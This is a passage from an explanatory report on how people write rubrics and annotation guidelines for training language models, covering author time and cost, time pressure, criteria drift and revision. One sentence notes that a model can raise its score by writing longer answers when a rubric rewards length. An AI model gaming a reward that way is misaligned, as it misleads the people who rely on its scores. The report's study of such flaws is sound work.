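| *Mind2Web 2* | Not given | 130 | About 4,400 | 1,000+ | 8 h | 14 min | Yes |
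| Wang and colleagues | 38 | 80 | About 2,450 | 800–1,600 | 10–20 h | 20–39 min | Reviewers' time apparently excluded |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3 per rubric | 101 | 2,593 | 2,800+ | 28 h | 65 min | Probably |
| Starace and colleagues | At least 3 per rubric | 20 | 8,316 | No total | Many tens of hours | 7 min, if a rubric takes 50 h | Yes |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | Not given | – | – | – |
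| HealthBench | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | Not given | – | – | – |

### Why the figures differ so much

The clinicians received ready-made cases with a median transcript of 419 words, so they could read one in a few minutes. In ResearchRubrics, reports by Google's Gemini agent averaged about 7,500 words, and the authors had to anticipate what a good report of that length would contain. For PaperBench, the authors had to understand an entire research paper and break the work of reproducing it into steps.

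Authors also need time to find out what the right answer is. A doctor can often tell from experience what belongs in a chart, but the ProfBench authors wrote questions that would normally take a several-page report to answer, and they could search the internet for evidence to support their criteria. The PaperBench team sometimes had to ask the original researchers what an ambiguous passage meant. They contacted 42 researchers to find 20 who would help.

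Review adds to the work. In ResearchRubrics, a second expert sent comments back to the first until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. ProfBench reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. No human reviewed the clinicians' rubrics, and the automatic test checked only whether a rubric separated two notes, so a rubric could pass while omitting something important that both notes got right or both got wrong.

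The number of criteria in a rubric is a poor guide to how much work it took to write. One PaperBench rubric has 1,963 criteria, but 1,815 of them only check that a particular experiment ran. Many of those are probably near-copies, which would explain why PaperBench rubrics seem to take extremely long to write but little time per criterion.

Writing time also varies between authors. In a small 2026 study, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, two experts revised an annotation guideline by three methods. When they edited the text directly, expert A took 26 minutes and expert B took 81, though B changed nearly six times as many words. When they answered questions about the guideline instead, A took 223 minutes and B took 136. A vendor that set its target time from one author using one method could be off by several times for the next author.

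### An extra hour compared with the cost of computing

At $100 an hour, a ProfBench task would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in authors' time, and a ResearchRubrics task about $2,800. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. Whether it is prohibitive for a lab depends partly on how much the lab will spend on computing for the same task.

Mechanize, the task seller behind the $2,400 estimate that Barber and Denain cite, argues that cheap tasks are a false economy. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculate that figure for one reinforcement learning (RL) task like this:

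500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. The $15 was the public price of output from the model Grok 4, and a lab could earn that price by selling the computing time instead of training with it. The 64 attempts come from DeepSeek's training of its R1 model. The five uses are an assumption about how often a lab reuses a task across research and production runs.

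The attempt length in that calculation was a forecast. When the essay appeared in August 2025, Mechanize was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which lowers the total to $480. The essay therefore put the sensible minimum price at about $500 per task, but predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars within about a year. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000, which is mostly below that prediction.

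An extra hour of an author's time, at $100, pays for itself if it cuts the chance of wasting $2,400 of computing on a faulty rubric by a little over 4 percentage points. If only $480 of computing is at risk, the hour has to cut that chance by about 21 points. If a rubric teaches the model something harmful, the loss is greater than the wasted computing, so a smaller reduction would justify the hour.

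Labs also care how many tasks they can afford. A hypothetical lab with $10 million to spend on tasks and computing combined could buy tasks at $100 or $2,000 each.

| Kind of task | Computing per task | Number at $100 each | Number at $2,000 each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task for an agent | $2,400 | 4,000 | 2,270 | 43% |
| Written report of 12,000 tokens | $58 | 63,000 | 4,900 | 92% |

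On a fixed budget, a lab that pays authors 20 times as much for long agent tasks gives up less than half of its tasks, because computing takes most of the money. Mechanize's argument works well for those tasks but much less well for written answers, where labs most need rubrics. The 12,000 tokens match the average Gemini report in ResearchRubrics, and a reply to a medical question would be far shorter. An agent's searches and reasoning would add to the $58, but probably not for a simple chat reply.

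Grading can push the computing cost back up. Starace and colleagues estimated that using a model to grade one PaperBench attempt against its long rubric cost about $66. If a lab trained on such a task with 64 attempts per round, grading one round would cost about $4,200, as much as 42 hours of an author's time.

Mechanize's own staff gave the main reply to the essay in a recorded conversation, *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*. Niederman, Yang and Erdil discuss why labs pay more for evaluations, the tests researchers use to compare models, than for training tasks. Stephen Yang, an engineer, explains that a training algorithm learns much less from each example than a human researcher does, so it needs far more tasks, and labs prefer to buy a very large number of cheaper ones.

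Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay containing the $2,400 estimate, said in a conversation that a typical training run uses each task only a couple of times, because a model that sees too little variety won't generalise well. The computing spent on each task is therefore "kind of small". With two uses instead of five, the estimate falls to $960. The essay counted uses across several runs, so the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, but Erdil's account in the conversation gives labs much less reason to buy expensive training tasks.

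Erdil thinks evaluations deserve the higher price because labs run them repeatedly on successive versions of a model. In the Canvas Medical figures, the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000 at $100 an hour, while writing and scoring notes for all seven versions cost about $25,000 in computing. At that rate, roughly $3,600 a version, the total computing cost would not exceed the value of the clinicians' time until about the 26th version.

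Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the conversation, which discusses an evaluation the company had just published. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but a lab can use the 4-point threshold only if it knows how much an extra hour improves a rubric. None of the projects in the table compared rubrics that the same authors wrote with more and less time.

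## What time pressure does to a specification

The value of an extra hour depends on how the author would use it. An author who has one hour for the ibuprofen rubric instead of three has to skip something, and the rubric's faults depend on what they skip. The account below of how this happens is a hypothesis, though research on related work supports parts of it.

### The shortcuts

A rubric author can easily save time by reading fewer sample answers. Suppose one answer in ten recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease. An author who reads 20 answers has an 88% chance of seeing that mistake at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), but one who reads five has a 41% chance and will probably leave the penalty out of the rubric. If the model then generates 16 answers to each prompt during training, as in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them contains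 the mistake.

Even a large sample won't show every problem, so authors also have to imagine unusual users, such as a parent asking on behalf of a child or someone who takes five other medicines. A hurried author will think of fewer of them and so leave more out of the specification. Contradictions may survive too. The criteria "is short and plain" and "names every medicine that interacts with ibuprofen" look compatible until the author tries them on the user who takes five other medicines.

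Authors can also copy criteria from their earlier rubrics. "Tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor" is worth 3 points in the ibuprofen rubric but may deserve far more in a rubric about a riskier drug, so copying the points along with the line could give it too little weight. Copying facts is more dangerous, because a line that rewards stating a daily maximum of 4 grams is right for paracetamol in healthy adults but badly wrong for ibuprofen. Stock phrases such as "accurate and helpful" fit any prompt because they are vague.

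Some criteria are also much quicker to write than others. "Under 150 words" and "mentions blood pressure" take seconds to write, and anyone can check them. Before writing "explains the risk without exaggerating it", the author has to decide what would count as exaggeration. A hurried author will probably write plenty of criteria about length, format and named facts, and few that call for judgement. Such a rubric leaves out needed criteria and gives too much weight to surface features, which earn most of the points. Gunjal and colleagues promoted rubrics partly to avoid this reliance on surface features in reward models.

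Rao and Callison-Burch's graders agreed less often on criteria that called for critical analysis, so a vendor that judged rubrics by grader agreement could even rate such a hurried rubric higher.

### Hasty instructions and the workers who repair them

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives rubric or guideline authors different amounts of time for the same task and compares the results. It would not be hard to adapt the essay-writing experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), which varied whether participants had enough time and whether they had early, continuous, late or no access to a language model. A grader counted how many arguments from a prepared list each essay contained. For rubrics, the list could hold the criteria that a panel of experts considered essential.

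The closest research is on crowdsourcing, in which a requester posts small paid tasks online for strangers to complete. The requester's instructions serve the same purpose as an annotation guideline. In *WingIt*, Manam and Quinn (2018) assume that requesters are too busy to perfect their instructions and argue that "hastily written instructions should be welcomed and supported", with workers fixing the flaws.

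The WingIt system lets a worker who finds an unclear instruction either ask a question or edit the text. Either way, the worker has to guess what the requester meant. In one version, the worker waits up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct the guess. In another, the worker continues without waiting, and the guess becomes part of the instructions for everyone else unless the requester later overrules it.

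Manam and Quinn tested the system with 304 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They wrote 34 search tasks and planted 65 ambiguities in them. For example, one task was to find the release date of the Harry Potter movie, with no indication of which one.

| What workers could do about unclear instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% |
| Edit the text, without waiting for a reply | 40% |
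| Ask a question, without waiting for a reply | 41% |
| Ask a question and wait for a reply | 63% |
| Edit the text and wait for a reply | 64% |

These percentages are based on 102 answers in each group, so workers who repaired the instructions by themselves gained only one or two correct answers, which could easily be chance. When the requester replied, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high. Workers often noticed an ambiguity but resolved it wrongly, and their guesses misled later workers. When asked for the price of an iPhone, some gave it in dollars and others in rupees.

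The experiment therefore supports writing instructions hastily only if the requester stays available. Even then, more than a third of the answers were wrong, and workers guessed at most 25 of the 65 ambiguities correctly. A grader applying a rubric during training gets no reply from the rubric's author, who may have left the project by then, and usually has no way to report a problem.

Manam and Quinn played the requesters and deliberately planted the ambiguities, so their experiment can't show that haste makes instructions unclear. Nouri (2024), in *Automated Writing Assistance for Task Description Clarity in Crowdsourcing*, points to inexperience instead, citing earlier research in which novice requesters failed to write clear and complete descriptions. If inexperience is the main cause, training may help a new author more than another hour would.

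### Writing software tests under pressure

Software testers work much like rubric authors. They read a description of what a program should do and write test cases, each giving a situation and the result a correct program would produce. If they overlook a situation, the program can fail there without anyone noticing.

In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues studied 54 students at Aalto University in Finland. The students wrote test cases for a cash machine and an online shop, and looked for defects in the written requirements, such as no rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. Each student worked under time pressure in one session and without it in the other. The pressure came from a score multiplier that shrank by the minute, from 1.8 for finishing in 5 minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85 minutes.

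The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Average result | With pressure | Without pressure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.02 |
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.19 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.28 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 | 0.65 |

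Under pressure, students worked much faster and did about as well. This is the best evidence against the idea that less time must mean a worse specification. But the cut in time was moderate, from a little over an hour to about 45 minutes, judging by the averages, and the students chose their own pace. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the test-case score runs from −0.38 to 0.42, so the data do not exclude a small or even a moderate loss.

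The test-case score measured how many relevant inputs, outputs and kinds of situation a student included. It did not measure clarity, and Mäntylä and colleagues acknowledge that students under time pressure may have written less clearly. Their result therefore applies to omissions but not to vague wording. Under the same scoring, a rubric with the line "short and plain" would do as well as one that specified how short.

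They also suggest that pressure suits finding as many things as possible better than producing a single correct result. Rubric writing involves both, since an author first collects possible criteria and then has to get the wording and weight of each one right. A deadline may harm the second stage more.

Experience may also affect how people respond to time pressure. Students who had worked in software found more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while the others found fewer (4.1 against 5.1), but this difference in response was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Expert authors might cope better with deadlines for the same reason, but many of them are experts in subjects such as chemistry or law and are new to writing rubrics.

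In *Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing*, Salman and Turhan (2018) asked 87 graduate students to write test cases for a music app, giving some 60 minutes and others 30. The experimenter also kept reminding the 30-minute group of the time, so the effect of the shorter limit can't be separated from the effect of the reminders. Time pressure significantly affected coverage but not how well the students thought they had done, which Salman and Turhan interpret as overestimation. If rubric authors are similar, a vendor can't find out that a deadline is too short by asking them whether they did a good job.

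The size of the time cut may help explain why the two experiments differ. Salman and Turhan halved the time, while the students in Finland who could set their own pace cut theirs by roughly a third. Some vendors have cut target times by more than half.

### The wider evidence from software

Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) reviewed 102 papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*. Among those that statistically tested a measured outcome, nine linked time pressure to lower quality and three to higher quality. Two of those three found differences so small that chance could easily explain them (p above 0.9), and the third relied on a simple correlation. The reviewers suspect quality falls because people spend less time on the work rather than because pressure makes them less capable.

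Most of the papers measured programming or testing, but some describe the shortcuts that people take when they write requirements and other documents:

- Designers in one survey named lack of time or budget as the most common reason for not recording why they had made a decision.
- Interviews suggest that people under pressure cut corners on requirements and documentation.
- Managers said that when they allowed too little time, they forced developers to reuse more code.
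- In an experiment on choosing software to buy, people under pressure concentrated on general topics and gave less attention to details.

Reusing code is similar to copying criteria from an old rubric, and a writer who neglects details could easily miss unusual cases. In a case study at a telecom company, however, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of the defects, including 70% of the faulty algorithms but only 17% of the missing or wrong functions. Missing functions are the closest equivalent to missing criteria, so haste may cause fewer omissions than the hypothesis suggests.

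The software research also offers two ways to reduce the harm of a short deadline. One experiment found that several testers working separately under pressure could together find about as many defects as unhurried testers, with 59% less effort. A vendor could try the same with rubrics by asking three authors to spend an hour each on the same prompt and then merging their lists. Removing duplicates and settling contradictions would use up some of the saved effort. In the software-buying experiment, people searched for information best when they were under pressure and had to write down their reasons. Asking rubric authors to justify each criterion might help similarly, although hurried authors may not have time.

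### Exam questions written by busy clinicians

Medical schools depend on doctors and lecturers to write exam questions alongside their other work, much as vendors depend on professionals who write rubrics on the side. Karthikeyan, O’Connor and Hu (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, searched 1,997 articles and found 13 relevant studies. In four of these, researchers suggested writers' lack of time only as a possible explanation for poor questions. The experiments in the review mostly concern training and peer review, so they give no effect size for time.

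Flawed exam questions are common. In *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, reviewers checked 1,925 exam questions by 50 faculty members and found only 28.8% free of flaws. About 11% of the multiple-choice questions contained vague language. In 21%, the correct answer was the longest option, so a student could gain marks by choosing long answers. Similarly, a model can raise its score by writing longer answers if the rubric rewards length.

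Busy teachers may well have rushed these questions, but the flaws could have other causes. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* reports that the frequency of flaws in one set of exams fell from 67% in 2009 to 36% in 2010 and 21% in 2011. The teachers are unlikely to have gained enough free time to explain such a large drop, and it is more plausible that they learned which flaws to avoid.

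Some vague wording would probably remain however much time an author had. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a British survey of 70 examiners, in which 51 took "always" to mean 100% of the time and three took it to mean 80%. An author could spend all day on a criterion containing "always" without suspecting that readers would disagree about what the word means.

These studies cover exam questions, mostly multiple-choice. A marking scheme for essays would be closer to a rubric, because its author also has to anticipate other people's answers.

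### Why short limits can work for judging

Research on labellers seems at first to contradict the case for more time. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that time limits improved crowd workers' judgements of how relevant news articles were to a search topic, and recommended 25 to 30 seconds per article.

In the thesis version, Maddalena's *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, workers in the United States and India rated articles on a four-point scale. Maddalena compared their majority verdicts with earlier ratings by six information-studies students. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

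| Time to view each article | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The best result came from showing the article for exactly 30 seconds and not letting workers answer sooner. Without a limit, the median judgement took about 13 seconds and three-quarters took less than 28, so the 30-second rule made most workers spend longer on each article than they would have chosen to. Its success is better evidence for preventing people from rushing than for hurrying them.

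The 15-second limit is a fairer test of pressure, and it made little difference to agreement. When Maddalena cut the time to 3 seconds in another experiment, agreement among US workers fell to 0.39, compared with 0.52 at 15 seconds. Agreement was also lower on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet damage to the eyes. Maddalena suggests that time limits may suit general subjects better, which is a reason to be cautious about applying them to specialist rubrics.

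A later study, *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), supports the finding that moderate limits do little harm to judging. Its 60 participants had 15, 30 or 60 seconds to judge each document or a short summary of it. The 15-second limit did not significantly reduce quality, but participants found it easiest to judge summaries when they had 60 seconds.

Haste probably harms judging less than it harms writing. A judge has the document on the screen and only has to choose a rating, while an author has to think of things nobody has mentioned yet. Maddalena also combined several workers' ratings of each article, so the others could outvote one careless worker, whereas a rubric often has a single author.

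## What repeated revision does to authors and their documents

An author with enough time can revise a specification to fix what the first draft missed. But revision also causes problems, and the term "iteration fatigue" is too vague to distinguish them. It can mean that the author is tired, that the author's standards have shifted, or that the document has filled up with patches. A few days off would help a tired author but would not fix a contradictory guideline.

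### Why first drafts need revision

Few authors can foresee every case. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) observes that writing comprehensive guidelines for crowd workers is often prohibitively hard, even when the concept seems simple. Suppose a guideline tells labellers to mark down responses that contain dosing advice. One labeller counts "take it with food" as dosing advice and another doesn't, and the author learns that the rule was unclear only from their disagreement.

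Annotation projects therefore usually try out a guideline before relying on it. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) and *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) describe much the same cycle:

1. The author drafts the guideline.
2. Several labellers apply it independently to the same small set of documents.
3. The author measures how often they agree.
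4. The author rewrites the passages that caused disagreements.
5. The labellers try the new version, and the cycle repeats until they agree often enough to start on the full dataset.

*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* recommends reaching a kappa of at least 0.8 before annotating the full dataset, and suggests from experience that two rounds are usually enough. Some projects need many more. *Auto-AdvER* (2024), which labelled car advertisements, went through ten iterations, with a university team writing the guideline and an industry team giving feedback.

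In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), most tasks began with very poor agreement. For a dialogue analysis task, three student assistants labelled the same sample three times, meeting after each attempt, and then labelled a new sample twice. The new sample was the fairer test because the students might have remembered their labels for the old one.

*LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) reports how well labellers agreed under each version of its guideline. The labellers sorted passages from peer reviews by the kind of weak reasoning the reviewer had used to dismiss a paper.

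| Round | What the labellers worked from | Kappa | Kappa on re-annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One set of reviewing guidelines | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | The same, plus a conference's guidelines | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | The same, plus examples of each category | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The largest gain came with the examples, but agreement was still well below 0.8. The repeat figures are so close to the originals that luck is an unlikely explanation.

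Practice is harder to rule out as a cause of rising agreement, so an author may credit a revision's new wording for an improvement that came from the labellers' experience. *Developing a cardiovascular disease risk factor annotated corpus* (2016), which describes building a collection of Chinese medical records, reports low agreement only in the first iteration and says the labellers had probably not yet got used to the guideline and the software.

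People can also become familiar with a specification without applying it any better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who graded chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They confused some criteria with others and gave good marks to long answers with many references, even when the references were mediocre.

The cycle also depends on labellers being able to report problems to the author. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), researchers used feedback from internal labellers to improve the guidelines and training videos for external ones. The external labellers, who had no direct contact with the researchers, never sent feedback on the training materials. Labellers who work through a vendor often have no direct contact with the author either.

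### Criteria drift

Even an author who works alone may need several versions, because reading answers changes what the author wants. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) described a similar problem among labellers. For example, a person's idea of spam email can change as they label it, which makes their labels inconsistent.

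In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in people writing criteria and named it criteria drift. They gave nine practitioners who had built products with language models up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks for a model's answers, using a tool called EvalGen. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or organisations from each of 100 tweets and described each one in a sentence.

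EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, delete or add to. They then marked answers as good or bad while the tool wrote several possible checks for each criterion and looked for the ones that best matched their marks. Seven participants started with the criteria. The other two chose to mark five to ten answers first.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had a rule that the extracted names must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer containing a name that wasn't. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

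Another rule banned hashtags, but the participants had not settled what that meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. A third said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The participants needed criteria to mark the answers, but they found out what their criteria were by marking answers. Two participants started by marking answers, and one of them said that he or she could not have worked out all the rules from the prompt alone. People who started this way still refined their criteria as they marked more.

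Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would stop changing with more time, because people changed them in response to the particular answers they saw, but the sessions were too short to test this. An author who keeps reading answers from one model will probably find fewer new kinds of mistake over time, so the criteria may stop changing for a while, until a new model makes different mistakes. The participants had also answered a Twitter post about validating automatic evaluations, so they may have been unusually willing to question their own criteria.

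Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested the idea with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. For each of three prompts, participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria, then about 15 minutes reading three models' answers and adding or revising criteria.

The dietitians wrote or revised about as many criteria after reading as they had written before. The topics of the criteria changed more than the number did, as these averages per dietitian show.

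| Subject of the criteria | Before reading answers | After reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Adapting advice to the user | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Some changes were clearly useful. One dietitian added a line excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended diets she considered potentially harmful. Other new criteria only described what the answers already did. For example, after one answer opened by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added a criterion that the answer should give a verdict right away.

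Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written this way may fit the sample answers too closely. In training, a criterion that every answer already meets has little value, because it raises every score equally. An author can reduce the risk by writing a first draft before opening the answers, as these participants did.

The study had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes without reading answers, and all participants were asked to refine or add criteria. The results therefore show that authors change their criteria at this stage, but not how much of the change comes from reading the answers and how much from having a second try.

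Some apparent drift may just be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Individual scores varied much more, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. They estimate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that the person's view had changed.

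The researchers' scores changed more than their priorities. The influence of originality, feasibility and the other qualities they rated on their overall verdicts stayed about the same. Clarity ratings were among the least repeatable, with a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.60 for originality.

These raters had a fixed list of qualities, so they couldn't add a new one, as the EvalGen users wanted to. If authors are like them, an author who suddenly wants to tighten "short and plain" might do well to wait a day, but one who has just noticed a missing safety warning has a much better reason to revise.

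### Labels made under an old version

When an author changes a guideline halfway through a project, the labels from the first half follow the old rules. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a real revision. Between 2021 and 2024, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records US protests, tightened its definition of a protest. Nurses picketing a hospital during a strike counted under the 2021 edition but not the 2024 one.

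Three language models labelled the same 3,249 texts under both editions. For comparison, the researchers also reworded two other definitions of protest without changing their rules.

| Labelling model | Labels that differed between editions | Labels that differed after rewording only | Texts counted as protests, 2021 and 2024 editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.7% | 5.6% | 68.6%, 61.3% |
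| Qwen 3.6 27B | 13.0% | 8.7% | 66.1%, 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 12.0% | 72.0%, 70.3% |

The direction of the changes suggests that the new rule mattered more, at least for Gemma, than the middle columns might seem to show, with more than half of the changes appearing to come from new wording. Of the roughly 315 Gemma labels that differed, 264 went from counting a text as a protest to not counting it, and only 10 went the other way. Sonnet's results are harder to interpret because about 5% of its protest labels changed when it ran the same prompt again.

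If 10% of labels changed in a set of 30,000, about 3,000 would be out of date. That estimate may be high for ordinary data, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. Human labellers might also respond differently from models. But the consortium's revision was fairly modest, and two definitions written by different organisations disagreed on up to 72% of the texts.

A project can avoid mixing labels made under different versions of its guideline by discarding the early ones. *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), which labelled causes and effects in news reports, treated the first round of labelling as training and discarded its labels. But it also updated the guideline after every later round, and kept the labels from those rounds.

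Relabelling everything after each revision would be expensive. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the records that a revision could affect, relabelling them automatically where the new rule gives a definite result, and sending only the doubtful cases to people. For example, if a medical guideline is revised to add a rule about kidney disease and dosing, the lab can skip every answer that doesn't mention a dose. Identifying outdated labels also requires a record of which version of the instructions each labeller was using, which is easy to forget when the instructions change several times in a week.

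### Patches and long documents

Authors often deal with a newly discovered problem by adding a line. The best figures come from a comparable kind of writing, the prompts that software developers write for language models. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 revised prompts from 243 software projects. Of the 1,463 changes it found, 30.1% added something, 8.8% removed something and only 2% reorganised what was already there.

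Instructions and constraints, the part of a prompt that most resembles a specification, accounted for about 60% of the changes to particular components. Developers added to them almost four times as often as they removed from them. They added and removed background information equally often, so they were evidently willing to delete some kinds of text.

People who write scoring criteria may behave similarly. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a small study of a scoring tool called Attune, reports that four participants added criteria after reading individual cases. One added the patient's age alongside blood loss, because losing blood is more serious for a child. Participants seldom deleted criteria, and did so because a line was redundant, overlapping or too specific.

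Patches can contradict the older text around them. In one prompt, developers asked for chapters that were "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!" In another, they cut the code the model should write at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left an instruction at the bottom to write the next 400.

Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, or about 1.2% of the revised prompts. If every revision carried that risk and nobody fixed the inconsistencies, a document would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one after 30 revisions. The true risk per revision could be higher, because the researchers checked only the 205 revisions that a language model had flagged as suspicious.

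Poor records make old patches hard to remove. Developers mentioned the prompt in only 21.9% of the notes they saved with their changes, and most of those notes were as vague as "Update prompts". Someone who inherits the document can't tell whether an odd clause prevents a serious mistake or deals with a problem that disappeared two models ago, so leaving it in is safer for them, even if it makes the document worse.

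People also have trouble remembering the rules as documents grow. Three of Shankar and colleagues' nine participants struggled to remember all their criteria while marking answers. One of them had started with only seven suggestions and deleted some. A labeller with a 40-page guideline must rely much more on memory or keep looking things up.

Guidance on how long guidelines should be is mostly advice rather than test results. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends short, simple guidelines for crowd workers, who earn a set amount per item and may avoid a project with complicated instructions. Vendors' staff and full-time employees can handle longer ones, particularly if the document is searchable and a summary with examples appears beside each item. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't tell an author when another page would do more harm than good. To find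 out, researchers would need to give labellers shorter and longer versions of the same rules and compare their mistakes.

### Tired authors

The most direct evidence on authors' mental load is a handful of remarks. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that grades a user's rubric against a rubric for rubrics and suggests improvements. In one of their studies, six volunteers wrote a rubric, used it to assess a piece of writing, and revised the rubric as often as they liked, in sessions of about 45 minutes.

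One volunteer said that judging the rubric and the essay at the same time "felt like my brain was splitting in two". Another felt burdened by switching between the roles of teacher and editor. Both still found the process useful. The first said that using the rubric immediately helped expose its flaws, and the second said it helped clarify what to evaluate.

The volunteers went through 1.9 revision cycles on average, and the scores a language model gave their rubrics rose by 7.5 points out of 100. The researchers compared the model's essay marks with those of two English tutors but didn't check its rubric scores in the same way, which makes the improvement less certain. They also didn't use a questionnaire to measure mental load. Because the volunteers made so few revisions in less than an hour, the study can't show what happens to an author on the twentieth version of a guideline.

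In a separate experiment on writing rubrics, one of 36 participants complained that the tool's suggestions were so long that reading each one and cutting it down created more work. Some of the strain in both studies may therefore come from the tool.

EvalGen's designers seem to have expected fatigue, since they labelled the button for finishing the marking "I'm Tired". They report that three of the nine participants either went back to iterate on their criteria or stopped because they were "satisfied or tired", but do not separate these outcomes. More than half of the participants said they would have liked to iterate further with more time.

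The closest evidence on how quality changes over a longer stretch of writing comes from crowd workers who wrote questions about passages of text. *Cascading Biases* (2022) examined whether they took more shortcuts, such as copying from the passage or spending little time, as they completed more items. It found practically no relationship, with correlations ranging from −0.09 to 0.02. Some workers may still have got tired, since growing skill could have offset the fatigue and those who felt tired may have stopped.

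Labellers report a similarly mild effect. Among seven people who rated the psychological depth of stories for *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one thought fatigue would have changed their ratings and two said "maybe". The group's pace stayed stable.

Practice, however, can make the work faster. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that labellers got faster over roughly their first 25 tweets. Rubric authors have more to work out for each item, so they may gain less from practice. Still, the clinicians who wrote rubrics for Canvas Medical all said their time per case had fallen or stayed the same.

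### Fatigue or changing requests

Fatigue and changing requests should affect an author's work in different ways. Fatigue should lower quality as the hours add up, even when the instructions stay the same, and quality should recover after a break. A change in the request should cause problems for all authors at once, including those who have just joined.

The accounts from vendors fit better with changing requests as the cause. The linguist who struggled to find stumpers slowed down at the same time as his colleagues, and the fact checker in the union survey blamed repeated changes to the instructions. By contrast, the clinicians and the crowd workers who wrote questions did broadly the same task repeatedly, and neither group showed a clear decline.

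This makes changing requests the more likely explanation for most of the decline that authors describe, but the case is far from settled, because the clinicians reported on their speed rather than the quality of their rubrics, and the crowd workers did much simpler writing. The two causes can also reinforce each other. An author who has to rework 20 finished rubrics because the lab changed its request will probably be tired by the last one, and may patch it instead of rewriting it.

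Vendors could investigate this with records many probably already keep. They could compare how often reviewers return rubrics before and after each change in the instructions, separately for new authors, long-serving authors and those just back from a break.

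## Tools that help people write clearer specifications

Several kinds of tool help authors notice faults while writing, which saves everyone a round of revision later, and leave the writing to a person. Researchers have mostly tested these tools on people writing instructions for crowd workers, a task much like writing annotation guidelines, and only occasionally on rubric authors. Researchers rarely measured how long the writing took, so it is often unclear whether a tool reduces the work or passes it to somebody else.

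### Automatic checks of wording

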